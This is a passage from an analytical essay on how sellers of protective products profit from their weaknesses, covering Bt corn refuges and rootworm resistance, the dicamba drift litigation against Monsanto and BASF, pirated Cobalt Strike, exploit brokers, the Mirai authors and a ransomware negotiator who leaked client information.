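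The bigger change was to mix the refuge seed into the bag with the Bt seed, usually at 5%. Farmers then plant the refuge automatically, so compliance largely stopped being a problem in the Midwest. The change also suited the companies, because shrinking the refuge from 20% to 5% lets a farmer who follows the rules plant Bt seed on 95 of every 100 acres instead of 80, an increase of 19%.

Mixed seed works less well against the corn earworm, a moth whose larvae feed on the ears. Pollen from the Bt plants lands on the refuge plants, so some of their kernels contain toxin. For *Evaluation of structured and seed-blend refuges for corn earworm*, Vyavhare, Buntin and colleagues (2026) trapped moths emerging from test plots in Texas and Georgia. Two of the co-authors were from the seed company Bayer. A mix with 20% refuge seed produced 61% to 91% of the moths that a separate refuge of the same size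 would have produced.

Southern farmers who plant mixed seed must also plant a separate refuge, because the earworm feeds on Bt cotton as well as Bt corn. Vyavhare and colleagues cite an EPA review of the companies' own reports, which found that only about 10% do. One cause they list is farmers' difficulty getting high-yielding seed without Bt, which seed companies could fix.

In 2020 the EPA proposed mandatory farm visits and a rule that farmers would lose access to Bt seed for two years after a single year of violations. Cotton growers objected to the enforcement role this would give the companies, according to Agri-Pulse's *Objections raised to EPA proposal to protect use of Bt traits*. The EPA was also considering doubling the share of refuge seed mixed into each bag from 5% to 10%. The corn growers' association, NCGA (2020), opposed this because the agency had given no data on how much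 it would help. EPA (2021) published a revised plan, which the agency would apply by amending each company's registrations. The agency's description of the rules still lists 5% for mixed seed in the Midwest and loss of access only after two years of violations.

### Research that needed the seller's permission

University scientists could have checked the companies' work, but the licence tag on every bag of engineered seed barred buyers from using it for research. Scientists at public universities had always been free to buy and test a pesticide, a fertiliser or a tractor, but they had to ask the company before testing Bt seed.

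*Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed* (Sappington, Ostlie and colleagues, 2010) describes how universities had to negotiate with companies project by project, and how scientists could not be sure that a company would let them finish a study or publish it. Comparing several companies' seeds required a separate agreement with each, and any company could pull out if its product was doing badly. The EPA also kept scientists with company agreements off its advisory panels, which excluded many of the people who knew the insects best, because they needed such agreements to do their work.

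In February 2009 a group of corn-insect scientists complained to the EPA that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions". The complaint came from 26 scientists in the version reproduced in GRAIN's *Crop scientists say biotechnology seed companies are thwarting research*, and from 24 in the version printed by Sappington and colleagues. They withheld their names from the public record because nearly all of them needed the seed companies' cooperation. Their spokesman, Elson Shields of Cornell University, wrote that companies gave or refused permission depending on how "friendly" a scientist seemed, according to Scientific American's *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?*

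The companies had some reason for caution, since competitors could use research access to learn their secrets and campaigners were ready to publicise poor studies. These risks justify control over seed still in development, as the protesters accepted, but they are a weaker argument for controlling seed that any farmer could buy.

The protest partly worked. In June 2009 the American Seed Trade Association met with the companies and scientists in Ames, Iowa, and drafted a set of principles. A company would sign a multi-year agreement with a whole university, whose scientists could then do most kinds of research without asking permission. But the companies would not remove the research ban from their seed bags, and antitrust law prevented the association from forcing its members to adopt the principles. Two big companies said informally that scientists could breed resistant insects under the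 new terms, and two others said they could not. Breeding such insects is one of the main ways to learn how fast resistance will spread.

The researchers gained broader permission but still depended on the companies to grant it, much as outside testers of AI models depend on the companies that run them. In May 2010 some still complained that the companies were reluctant to allow independent analysis, according to Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (2010).

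### Rootworms in Iowa

The western corn rootworm is a beetle whose larvae eat corn roots. Corn rootworms cost American farmers $1 billion to $2 billion a year in lost crops and control measures. Companies began selling Bt corn to control them in 2003. Around 2010, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau, the Illinois entomologist Michael Gray wrote that after 15 seasons of Bt corn, "perhaps we should be surprised that resistance has not yet occurred".

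In 2009, Iowa farmers told the state university's advisory service that their Bt corn was bending and falling over. Gassmann, Petzold-Maxwell and colleagues (2011), in *Field-Evolved Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm*, collected beetles from four damaged fields and five others, bred them, and tested the newly hatched larvae on corn in the laboratory. After allowing for deaths on ordinary corn, 52% of the larvae from the damaged fields survived on corn with the toxin Cry3Bb1, compared with 17% of the others. All four damaged fields had grown corn with that toxin for at least three years running. Larvae from both groups of fields were equally vulnerable to a different type of toxin. These were the first Bt-resistant beetles found in the field.

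The study can't show whether farmers who skipped their refuges were to blame, because the researchers did not ask about refuges. Gassmann's later review suggests that refuges would have had trouble slowing resistance even if every farmer had planted one. None of the rootworm toxins reaches a high dose, and resistance is usually not recessive, so a larva with one resistant copy of the gene can often survive. Laboratory breeding experiments suggest that 5% to 20% of the gene copies were resistant at the outset. Adult beetles move only about 40 metres a day, and females often mate close to where they emerge, so many resistant beetles never meet a mate from a separate refuge.

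The earlier calculation gave about five generations to resistance when the gene starts at 5% and one in ten larvae with a single copy survives. Rootworms have one generation a year, and resistance appeared after six years. The match is partly luck, since the calculation leaves out susceptible larvae that survive a weak dose, which slow the spread of resistance. But it shows why a 20% refuge, the same size as the one for moths, was a poor fit for rootworms. Poor compliance probably made things worse, but the main mistake was the design, which the companies proposed and the EPA approved.

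Farmers and a university discovered the resistance. At the time, the companies monitored for it by testing a few rootworm populations from random places. In 2012, 22 experts on corn pests urged the EPA to act with some urgency, though some of what they wanted went beyond its legal powers, according to GBH's *Insect Experts Issue Urgent Warning on Using Biotech Seeds* (2012). The agency later replaced the random sampling. Under its *Framework to Delay Corn Rootworm Resistance*, companies must investigate reports of unexpected damage, test the insects and, if they are resistant, work with farmers within half a mile to switch crops or toxins.

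By then, rootworms that resisted Cry3Bb1 also resisted two similar toxins. Companies had started combining these toxins with a different type in 2009, but in many places only the different type still worked. In 2017, researchers found that rootworms in two Iowa fields resisted all four toxins on the market.

### Where refuges held

The worldwide record is mixed. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (Tabashnik and colleagues, 2023) covers 73 cases, each a combination of one pest species, one toxin and one country. There were 26 cases of practical resistance in 2020, up from 3 in 2005. "Practical" means that more than half the insects in a population are resistant and the crop protects less well in the field. In another 30 cases the pest had not become less vulnerable, and in the remaining 17 there were early signs of resistance. *Evaluating cross-resistance and synergy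 between Vip3Aa and Cry proteins from Bt* (Wang, Kerns and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest count of at least 35 cases in eight countries.

The rising number of resistance cases does not by itself show that refuges fail, because the number of toxins, countries and years of exposure has risen too. In 1997 modellers predicted that pests could adapt within three years, but some still have not after more than twenty. Comparing the same pest or the same toxin in different countries gives better evidence of whether refuges work.

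The pink bollworm, a moth whose caterpillars bore into cotton bolls, seemed likely to evolve resistance to Bt cotton in Arizona. It feeds mainly on cotton and has five generations a year there, and Bt varieties have made up more than half the state's cotton since 1997. Farmers planted refuges for the first ten years, and the moth stayed vulnerable to Bt. In 2006 the state switched to releasing sterile moths from aircraft, 11.4 billion by 2014, so that any resistant survivor would almost certainly mate with a sterile partner and leave no offspring. Between 2010 and 2018 inspectors opened 86,413 bolls of non-Bt cotton and found no larvae. The US Department of Agriculture declared the pink bollworm eradicated in 2018, and Tabashnik estimates that cotton farmers saved $192 million from 2014 to 2019.

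In India, where farmers planted few refuges, the same moth became resistant to two toxins in under ten years. In China, resistance began to rise while refuges were scarce, then fell when they became more common. India's cotton farms are mostly small, which makes refuges harder to organise, and the three countries differ in other ways. But the fall in resistance in China is hard to explain without the refuges.

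Australia and the United States used the same two toxins against closely related species of bollworm. Australia required a 70% refuge for one-toxin cotton, then replaced that cotton completely with a two-toxin version. Its bollworms were still vulnerable to both toxins when it switched to a three-toxin version in 2016. The United States required a refuge of as little as 4% and let one-toxin and two-toxin cotton overlap for eight years, and its bollworms became resistant to both toxins. The refuges may not account for the whole difference, because the species differ. *Operationalizing insect resistance management for commercialized Bt crops* (Yan, Jing and Wang, 2026) recommends that the American system respond to resistance faster and more consistently. Yan works for Syngenta, so this criticism does not come only from the companies' opponents.

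Insects need monitoring even where Bt crops have worked for a long time. The European corn borer stayed vulnerable to Bt corn for more than two decades, until resistance turned up in Nova Scotia in 2018. Resistance has since appeared in Quebec and Manitoba, according to *Sentinel monitoring for resistance to Bt toxins in European corn borer*.

### What the toxin is worth to the seller

A seed company has a stronger reason to keep its toxin effective than ICI had to get the dose of its emetic right. If the toxin fails, farmers notice the damaged corn and stop paying extra for the seed. G, as defined in the first section, is therefore well above zero, but the company collects it only while it holds the patent.

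Suppose refuges cost the seller $5 million a year in inspections, discounts and lost sales of Bt seed, and that without them insects become resistant after year 5. That timing is realistic, since the 16 cases of practical resistance known by 2016 had taken about five years on average to develop, according to Courthouse News. With refuges, the toxin would keep working until the patent ends and would still earn the seller $40 million a year from year 6 onward.

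| Patent years left | Cost of refuges | Sales they save | Gain to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50 million | $200 million | $150 million |
| 6 | $30 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| 5 | $25 million | $0 | −$25 million |

The break-even point is about five years and nine months. Below that, refuges lose the seller money, no matter how useful the toxin would have been to farmers and organic growers for decades afterwards. The seller's incentive to support refuges is strongest when the seed is new and nobody has seen resistance, and weakest late in the patent, when many farmers are using the seed.

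A company has even less incentive to pay for refuges when rivals sell the same toxin, because resistant insects from one company's fields also attack the others' corn. Suppose five companies share the market equally with ten patent years left, and refuges cost each company $1 million a year, or $10 million over the ten years. If all five pay, each keeps five more years of sales at $8 million a year, or $40 million. But if each company's refuges delay resistance by one year, a company that spends $10 million preserves only $8 million of its own sales, while the other four benefit without paying. With these figures, refuges are profitable for an individual company only if there are fewer than four sellers. Rivals whose toxins are merely similar face the same problem, because resistance to one toxin can carry over to the other.

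Each farmer bears the whole cost of planting a refuge but shares the benefit with neighbours. *Compliance or Complacency* (Elmore, Gassmann and Hodgson, 2010) compares this to the overgrazing of common land. That is a good argument for a rule that binds everyone, and it is why the EPA's requirements matter even to companies that want to protect their product.

Companies have also tried to coordinate. The Insecticide Resistance Action Committee, which pesticide makers set up in 1984, classifies insecticides by how they kill, so that farmers can alternate between types. Similar committees cover weedkillers and fungicides. The makers of Bt crops have a joint committee that compiles the compliance reports EPA receives. These bodies can keep one company from undercutting another on refuges, and the advice on alternating insecticides is useful, but they are not an independent check because their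 members sell the products.

Patents also reward a company for moving on to the next toxin. When an old toxin fails, a company with a newly patented replacement can win back its customers at a higher price and recover some of the income it lost to resistance. This recovered income is R, the income that a good defence destroys. A company with a replacement ready therefore has less to lose from resistance, though nothing in the Iowa case suggests that a company let a toxin fail on purpose.

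In March 2026 the USDA (2026) cleared a new Bayer corn that resists rootworm. Syngenta's Golden Harvest brand is offering hybrids with three rootworm toxins for the 2027 season, according to AgriNews' *Durastak hybrids provide three Bt protein stack for corn rootworm control* (2026). Farmers whose old seed no longer controls rootworm can buy these. Organic rules forbid engineered seed, so organic growers can't use them.

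## Dicamba weedkiller and the seeds that survive it

Bayer also sells soybeans and cotton that survive the weedkiller dicamba. The seeds came from Monsanto, an American company that Bayer bought in 2018. Dicamba kills broad-leaved plants, and farmers used to spray it mainly on pastures and cereal crops in cool weather, when few sensitive plants were growing nearby. Ordinary soybeans and cotton are very sensitive to it. Monsanto wanted seeds that could survive dicamba because its weedkiller Roundup had stopped working on some weeds. With the new seeds, farmers could spray dicamba over a growing crop in summer.

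Wind can carry dicamba droplets beyond the field being sprayed, which is called drift, and the chemical can also evaporate after spraying and travel as vapour. Careful spraying reduces drift, but vapour depends more on the chemical and the weather, so a farmer who follows the instructions can still injure a neighbour's crop.

A neighbour who grows ordinary soybeans can protect them by switching to Monsanto's tolerant seed, which is called defensive planting. If the tolerant seed costs $10 more per acre and dicamba injury costs $100 per acre, a farmer who has no use for dicamba still saves money on average by buying the seed once the chance of injury passes 10% a year. The chance may be 3% while few neighbours spray, but each new buyer can also spray, which raises the chance for everyone who has not yet bought. Unlike the emetic in paraquat, this defence clearly works, but only for farmers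 who grow soybeans or cotton, and Monsanto had no tolerant peach trees or tomatoes to sell.

### Two seasons without an approved spray

Monsanto and the German chemical company BASF both began developing dicamba-tolerant seed in the early 2000s and sued each other over the rights, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Bader Farms, Inc. v. Monsanto Company* (8th Cir. 2022). In the settlement, BASF gave up its seed technology in return for a payment on every acre planted with Monsanto's tolerant seed, so it stood to earn money from the seed as well as from dicamba. Both companies then worked on versions of dicamba that would evaporate less.

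The US Department of Agriculture cleared Monsanto's dicamba-tolerant cotton in 2015, before the EPA had approved any dicamba for spraying over it. Monsanto sold the seed anyway, as Xtend. It warned on a pink label on each bag that spraying dicamba over the crop was illegal, wrote to farmers, and gave them a discount because they could not yet use the seed's main feature. Many still sprayed older, more volatile dicamba. By July 2016 farmers in the Bootheel, the south-eastern corner of Missouri, had filed 115 complaints about dicamba damage. Monsanto also began selling tolerant soybeans in 2016.

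The EPA approved Monsanto's less volatile spray, XtendiMax, in November 2016, and BASF's version, Engenia, went on sale in 2017. Complaints rose sharply. Kevin Bradley, a weed scientist at the University of Missouri, estimated that dicamba injured 3.6 million acres of soybeans in 2017, and reported that state agriculture departments had investigated more than 2,700 complaints. Monsanto relied on Bradley's figures in 2018 when it asked the EPA to renew its approval. The less volatile sprays clearly had not solved the problem, though the figures don't show that they were worse than the old ones, because farmers were now allowed to spray and had planted more of the tolerant seed.

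### What the companies expected

Bader Farms, a large Missouri peach grower, sued Monsanto in 2016, and BASF became a defendant too. The farm had averaged about $2.3 million a year in peach sales from 2011 to 2014, and it blamed dicamba from surrounding fields for the decline of its orchards. The lawsuit made the companies' internal documents public.

In October 2015 Monsanto forecast how many dicamba complaints it would receive in each of the next five years. It expected 2,765 in 2017 and received 3,101, according to Investigate Midwest (2020), an American news outlet. The forecast assumed that Monsanto's new spray would go on sale in 2016 and put first-season complaints at 1,305, as reported in Sharecast's *Monsanto aware of damage crop systems would cause US farms*. The first season was actually 2017, so Monsanto received more than twice as many first-season complaints as it had forecast.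 The company had expected thousands of complaints even with the less volatile product.

The marketing documents were more damaging. The trial judge, Stephen Limbaugh, described them in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum and Order* (2020). If a farmer with no resistant weeds asked, "Why should I pay for something I don't need?", a 2013 Monsanto presentation suggested the answer "Protection from your neighbor." Monsanto's market research later found that defensive planting had driven the rapid adoption of Xtend seed in 2016. BASF listed defensive planting as a "Market Opportunity" while telling its staff to say publicly that its sales projections did not account for it.

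Monsanto also knew that many buyers would break the law. According to a 2014 presentation, made before the launch, 50% of growers intended to spray dicamba over the crop. In February 2016 a BASF employee warned Monsanto that illegal spraying had been widespread in cotton and would be "rampant" that year. After Monsanto announced the launch, BASF increased supplies of Clarity, its older dicamba product, and Clarity's sales rose from $60 million to $100 million in 2016.

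Every buyer of Xtend seed had to sign a licence, so Monsanto could have cut off farmers who sprayed illegally. It had reports that four growers were responsible for much of the damage in the Bootheel, but took no action against them. Bader Farms (2021) argued in its appeal brief that Monsanto refused to revoke licences because doing so would hurt sales. The brief is one side's case, but Monsanto did have that incentive. Sellers of Bt corn had the same reason to be lenient with customers who did not plant their refuges.

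### Keeping university scientists from testing the spray

Seed licences had already restricted outside research on Bt crops, and Monsanto also controlled access to its new dicamba spray. In 2015 it turned down university scientists who asked to measure how much the new formula evaporated. It told some that it did not want to compromise the approval process. According to the judge, it lied to others about whether it had enough of the product. It also asked BASF to limit university tests.

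Monsanto stopped its own field staff from spraying dicamba over Xtend crops too. Tina Bhakta, a Monsanto scientist, testified that the company's leaders blocked tests so that the formulas would "keep a clean slate" with the EPA. In a March 2015 email, Monsanto described the aim more cautiously, as preventing dicamba from moving off the test fields during the EPA's review. But Bhakta also acknowledged relief that earlier tests had used only small plots, which reduced the risk of dicamba moving elsewhere. Those small tests were therefore a poor guide to what would happen when farmers sprayed whole districts in summer heat.

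As a result, regulators approved the sprays before independent scientists could properly test how much they evaporated. Much of the outside evidence came from farmers' fields after the launch. In one survey shown to the jury, about 80% of respondents believed that nearby soybeans had shown symptoms even when the wind was not blowing towards them during spraying, which would point to vapour rather than careless spraying. But the judge admitted the survey only to show that the companies knew about complaints, and opinions about what caused an injury are weaker evidence than air measurements.

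### The defence, the verdict and the appeal

In its appeal brief, Monsanto (2021) argued that it was not responsible for farmers who sprayed dicamba "contrary to express warnings". It also noted that regulators had cleared the seed, which had advantages besides dicamba tolerance. For damage after 2016, it cited the less volatile formula in its defense, and it and Bayer blamed much of the remaining damage on spraying errors, according to Modern Farmer's *Court Orders Bayer to Pay $265 Million to Farm Hit by Dicamba* (2020). Monsanto's experts said that root rot had been killing Bader's trees since long before Xtend seed went on sale.

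Some of these arguments had merit. Farmers did spray illegally, and Limbaugh at first accepted that the warnings made such spraying unforeseeable, but he reversed that ruling in 2018. However, the pink label did not mention that dicamba could ruin a neighbour's crop, and the company's own survey had found that half of growers meant to spray. User error also does not fully explain why Monsanto expected thousands of complaints about a product it presented as the solution. The dispute over root rot was more evenly balanced, but the jury believed Bader's expert, who testified that the disease mainly attacks trees already weakened by something else.

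In February 2020 the jury awarded Bader $15 million for its losses and $250 million in punitive damages. That November Limbaugh cut the punitive award to $60 million, reasoning that Monsanto had shown conscious disregard for others but not malice, and that the harm was financial, not physical.

The appeals court upheld the $15 million in July 2022. Monsanto had relied on an earlier case in which Arkansas counties sued the makers of cold medicine that criminals had turned into methamphetamine. The makers won because the criminals' actions broke the chain of responsibility. The judges said dicamba was different because Monsanto had some control over farmers through its licence agreements. Also, people can get the benefit of cold medicine without misusing it, but in 2015 and 2016 farmers could not get the main benefit of Xtend seed without spraying illegally.

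The appeals court also upheld the finding that the two companies had conspired, but it threw out the punitive award because the jury had not judged BASF's conduct separately. Monsanto then settled with Bader, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri dismissed the remaining claim against BASF, according to the court's *Judgment on Remand* (2023). The appeals court disagreed with the dismissal and in April 2024 ordered a new trial on punitive damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *BASF Peach Orchard Pesticides Case Requires New Damages Trial* (2024).

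Claims Journal (2022) reported more than 100 lawsuits similar to Bader's. Bayer announced a dicamba settlement of up to $400 million in June 2020.

### Approved three times, struck down twice

Federal courts have twice cancelled the EPA's approval of spraying dicamba over crops. In 2020 a court faulted the agency for refusing to estimate how much damage dicamba had done, and in February 2024 a court in Arizona faulted it for not seeking the views of people harmed by drift, according to *Documents* (2026) from the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group that has sued the EPA over dicamba. The agency approved the sprays again between the two rulings.

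On 6 February 2026, exactly two years after the Arizona ruling, the EPA approved three products for two growing seasons, as DTN's *EPA Green Lights OTT Dicamba Again* (2026) reported. They are BASF's Engenia, Syngenta's Tavium and Bayer's Stryax, which is XtendiMax under a new name. The EPA (2026) called the conditions its strongest ever for dicamba. Growers may spray a crop at most twice, and the amount they may use in a year is half what it was.

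Bayer had a say in the rules. In May 2025 EPA officials gave the company two options for limiting vapour, which forms more readily in hot weather: a ban on spraying above 85°F (29°C), or a limit of 95°F (35°C) if farmers treated less of their land. Bayer chose the second, and the final rules closely resemble its choices. Regulators often discuss restrictions with manufacturers, who know their products best, but the 2024 ruling had criticised the EPA for leaving out the neighbours of farms that spray dicamba.

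Growers objected to the new conditions for the opposite reason, and in February the American Soybean Association (2026) asked a federal appeals court to review some of them as harmful to its members. Bayer's regional president said that farmers valued dicamba as a tool against weeds that had become resistant to other products, according to AgTechNavigator's *Bayer readies Stryax herbicide launch, following EPA dicamba registration* (2026). That need is real, and it is the main reason the EPA keeps reapproving dicamba after courts remove it. In September 2026 the Center for Food Safety, another campaign group, said that observers in the Midwest had seen at least as much damage that summer as ever. If a count confirms this, the new limits are not working.

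### Why keeping dicamba in place would have cost seed sales

In the first section's inequality, a maker gains more from a defence that works when G + πL exceeds K + R. Here, protecting everyone means keeping dicamba on the field where the farmer sprays it, which requires a spray that barely evaporates and no tolerant seed on sale until that spray is ready. G was small because the farmers who bought the spray had crops that could survive it, so they had little reason to pay for their neighbours' safety. K included the seed sales Monsanto would have lost by waiting two seasons.

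R was large, because farmers would have had no reason to plant tolerant seed defensively if the spray had not drifted. Suppose they planted five million acres of it a year purely for protection, and Monsanto made $10 an acre. That would be $50 million a year, or $250 million over five years. Even with K and G at zero, a possible $400 million payout would outweigh that gain only if the company put the chance of having to pay above 62.5%.

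Neighbours could see the damage, but proving who caused it was much harder. BASF said that dicamba could injure plants at levels too low to detect, and Bader could not identify whose spray had reached its trees. In earlier Missouri cases, people suing the makers of lead paint and a pregnancy drug had lost because of similar gaps in proof. Bader won partly because the appeals court treated the seed rather than the spray as the cause, and only Monsanto sold dicamba-tolerant seed. Monsanto's monopoly, which had made defensive planting profitable, also made it possible to hold the company responsible. If several companies had sold such seed, Bader might have lost.

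Liability may now be a weaker threat to pesticide makers in general. *Analysis-Pesticide makers stack wins against US environmental, public health groups* (Hickman, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court reined in thousands of lawsuits accusing Bayer of failing to warn that Roundup causes cancer. Claims like Bader's may survive, because Bader's case concerned the design of the whole system and how the companies marketed it, and did not depend on the wording of a pesticide label.

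The EPA could change the incentive more directly. Its current approval covers only the 2026 and 2027 seasons, so Bayer will need another to keep selling the spray for use over crops. If the new approval depended on the number of damaged acres, a spray that stayed in place would be worth far more to Bayer, and G would no longer be small.

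## Security firms that build attack tools, and defenders who attacked

Dicamba damages a neighbour's crop as a side effect of killing weeds, but some computer security companies sell defenders products that are designed to attack. In penetration testing, an organisation hires specialists to break into its own systems so that it can repair the weaknesses they find. Testers need tools that behave like the ones criminals use, because an alarm that catches a harmless imitation may miss a real intruder.

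Cobalt Strike is one of the best known of these tools. The American software company Fortra sells it for testing what an intruder could do after getting into a network. Testers place its main component, a small program called Beacon, on one of the organisation's computers and control it from their own server. Criminals control Beacon the same way, and use it to explore networks, steal data and install ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays.

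Testers use Cobalt Strike constantly and would soon notice if it stopped working, so Fortra has good reason to make it effective. G is well above zero in the first section's inequality. But most of the tool's victims had never bought it, and its effectiveness made the harm to them worse.

### Vetted buyers and pirated copies

Fortra assesses the risk of every order and trial request for Cobalt Strike, considering the buyer's location and whether the stated use is plausible. According to Cobalt Strike's website, the trial version does less than the full version, which marks the programs it generates so that investigators can trace them to a customer. MDSec, which sells another attack tool, gives most prospective buyers a two-hour video demonstration, partly so that its staff can meet them. Some AI companies also screen applicants for access to a more capable model.

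Vetting only screens people who place an order, but criminals stole older versions of Cobalt Strike, altered them to run without a licence and passed the copies around. Fortra has since changed the software to block the methods they used, but the change doesn't affect old copies already in circulation.

In 2021 attackers used a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike against Ireland's health service. They took over more than 80% of its computer systems and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline, according to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) connects the ransomware families that used pirated copies with more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries, though Cobalt Strike may not have been used in every attack.

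### Taking the copies offline

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares information about cyberattacks among healthcare organisations, to disrupt servers running pirated copies of Fortra's software. They could notify internet providers, which would take the servers offline. The case included copyright claims because the criminals had altered Microsoft's and Fortra's code.

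Britain's National Crime Agency led a larger operation with police from several other countries in the last week of June 2024. It targeted 690 copies at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) were offline by the end of the week.

In early 2025, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that unauthorised copies of the tool had fallen 80% over the previous two years. The figure is the company's own, and Fortra gave neither a starting number nor its counting method. The figure also leaves out what criminals used instead, the same omission that made OxyContin's crush-resistant tablet look better than it was.

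Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malicious software, provides an outside count, for a later period, of the servers that criminals use to control infected computers. It helped with the 2024 police operation but doesn't sell Cobalt Strike. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) lists Cobalt Strike alongside Sliver and Havoc, two other tools for penetration testers. Sliver is open source, so anyone can download it for free.

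| Control servers found | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 3,451 | 1,110 | −68% |
| Sliver | 1,904 | 3,008 | +58% |
| Havoc | 515 | 357 | −31% |
| All malicious software | 21,425 | 14,952 | −30% |

Cobalt Strike's fall was the largest since Spamhaus began tracking the tool, but Sliver's rise offset nearly half of that fall. The three testing tools together fell by 24%, less than malicious software as a whole. Spamhaus could not tell whether the takedowns had worked or criminals had changed tools. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a sharp, short-lived jump in Cobalt Strike servers in December 2025, so part of the drop may also come from an unusually high starting point.

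These counts are hard to reconcile with the 80% fall Fortra reported. If the 3,451 servers counted in late 2025 were left after such a fall, there would have been about 17,000 to begin with. Spamhaus found only 15,226 control servers of all kinds in the second half of 2023. Either criminals returned to Cobalt Strike during 2025, or Fortra was counting something different.

The longest record comes from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that Beacon's share in Mandiant's investigations fell from 28% in 2021 to 15% in 2022, and then every year to 2% in 2025. The biggest drop came before the court order, so the order cannot have started the decline, though the takedowns may have kept it going. But Cobalt Strike still accounted for about half of the attack-tool servers that the security company Recorded Future detected in 2025, according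 to the company's *2025 Year in Review*.

### The dispute over publishing attack tools

People who defend selling or publishing attack tools argue that skilled attackers will always have their own, while most defenders can't build one. Security companies can also study a widely available tool and learn to detect it.

Opponents reply that most criminals are not skilled. Legal copies of Cobalt Strike come with free training guides and videos, and the National Crime Agency said that pirated copies had let people with little or no expertise carry out damaging attacks. In a statement to a human rights organisation, Cobalt Strike (2021) accepted that its product would "inevitably" be misused "occasionally". That year, Mandiant encountered Beacon, Cobalt Strike's payload, more often than any other malicious program.

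Sliver's rise gives each side some support. Criminals had an alternative, so withdrawing Cobalt Strike from sale might not have prevented many attacks. But that alternative was also written for defenders, and its developers don't vet users. Fortra could use copyright law against criminals because their copies of Cobalt Strike were illegal, while Sliver's developers would find that much harder because they let anyone use their tool.

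Restricting a tool can also keep it from defenders. Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) quotes a complaint that Cobalt Strike's policies left security companies unable to defend against its misuse, along with a request that Cobalt Strike work with them. If a maker of protective software can't get a copy while criminals already have one, the vetting is keeping out the wrong people. Controlled sale still looks better than free release, because the seller can trace copies, change the product and go to court. That argument is much weaker if the seller also shuts out rival defenders, as the seed companies did with university scientists.

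### Selling flaws instead of fixing them

Other companies sell exploits, which are code or methods that turn a flaw in software into a working attack. The most valuable ones use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, often called zero-days. Governments buy them to get into the phones and computers of suspects and foreign officials.

Someone who finds such a flaw can report it to the software's maker, which can then fix it for everyone. Or they can sell it to a government, which needs it to stay unfixed. If the maker offers a single reward of $200,000 and an agency pays $50,000 a month for as long as the exploit works, the seller matches the reward after four months and earns more than it every month after that. This income is R in the inequality, because the repair that protects the public also ends the payments.

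The conflict is sharper for a company that sells both exploits and protective software. Suppose it has sold a government an exploit for a flaw. If its software blocks attacks that use the flaw, anyone who takes the software apart may discover the flaw, and the government's exploit may stop working. If the software doesn't block them, the company is leaving its customers open to an attack it knows about. Endgame, an American company that once sold exploits to governments, later moved into commercial defence. A company that stops selling exploits altogether no longer profits from unfixed flaws, but its customers mostly have to take its word that it has stopped.

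Exploit sellers can argue that police and intelligence agencies need a way into the devices of dangerous people, and that the harm stays small if only a few friendly governments can buy. Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, meant to sell only to the US government and select allies. Its general manager, Peter Williams, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* identifies the broker as Operation Zero. Operation Zero's customers include the Russian government.

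Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker the same day, according to CyberScoop. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, one official said the stolen tools "were intended to protect this Nation", and another said the same tools would have let Russia into millions of devices.

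Williams admitted that the thefts had cost the company $35 million, or more than $4 million per component. If most of that loss came from the components no longer being secret, it roughly shows how much an exploit seller could lose when somebody fixes a flaw. After the theft, the surest way to protect the owners of those millions of devices was to tell the software makers what to repair, but that would also have made the exploits worthless to Trenchant's legitimate customers.

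### Attackers who sold the protection

Paras Jha and Josiah White founded Protraf Solutions, an American company that sold protection against denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a website with traffic until it stops working. In 2016 they and Dalton Norman created Mirai, malicious software that took over poorly secured home devices, such as cameras and routers, and eventually linked more than 300,000 of them into a network.

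Jha and White launched denial-of-service attacks on organisations, then either demanded money to stop or offered to sell them protection, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a news site that Mirai had knocked offline. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2017), Jha admitted that the group had built the Mirai network partly to attack business competitors and to make hosting companies pay "protection money". Jha also attacked the network of Rutgers University, where he was a student, while the attacker's online accounts urged the university to buy protection.

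Jha and White were racketeers in Tilly's sense. Testing the protection they sold would not have exposed them, because their company was also the attacker and could stop the attack when the customer paid. To catch the fraud, someone had to find out where the attacks came from.

In September 2016 Jha posted Mirai's code online, so that having a copy would no longer identify him as the author. Within days other criminals were running their own versions, and in October one of their attacks disrupted Twitter, Netflix and Reddit for much of a day. Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth* reports that the code was still producing new botnets almost ten years later.

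The journalist Brian Krebs of KrebsOnSecurity publicly identified Jha and White as the likely authors in January 2017, eleven months before prosecutors unsealed their guilty pleas. All three men then helped the FBI extensively with other cases. In September 2018 a federal court in Alaska sentenced each to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered them to pay $127,000 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance*.

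### Negotiators who helped the extortionists

A company hit by ransomware may hire a specialist firm to negotiate with the criminals. Angelo Martino did this work at the American firm DigitalMint. From April 2023, the operators of the BlackCat ransomware paid him for confidential information about five clients' negotiating positions, which helped the criminals hold out for larger ransoms. The five clients paid a total of $75.25 million, according to American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators*. They might have paid much of that anyway, and nobody can say how much the leaks added.

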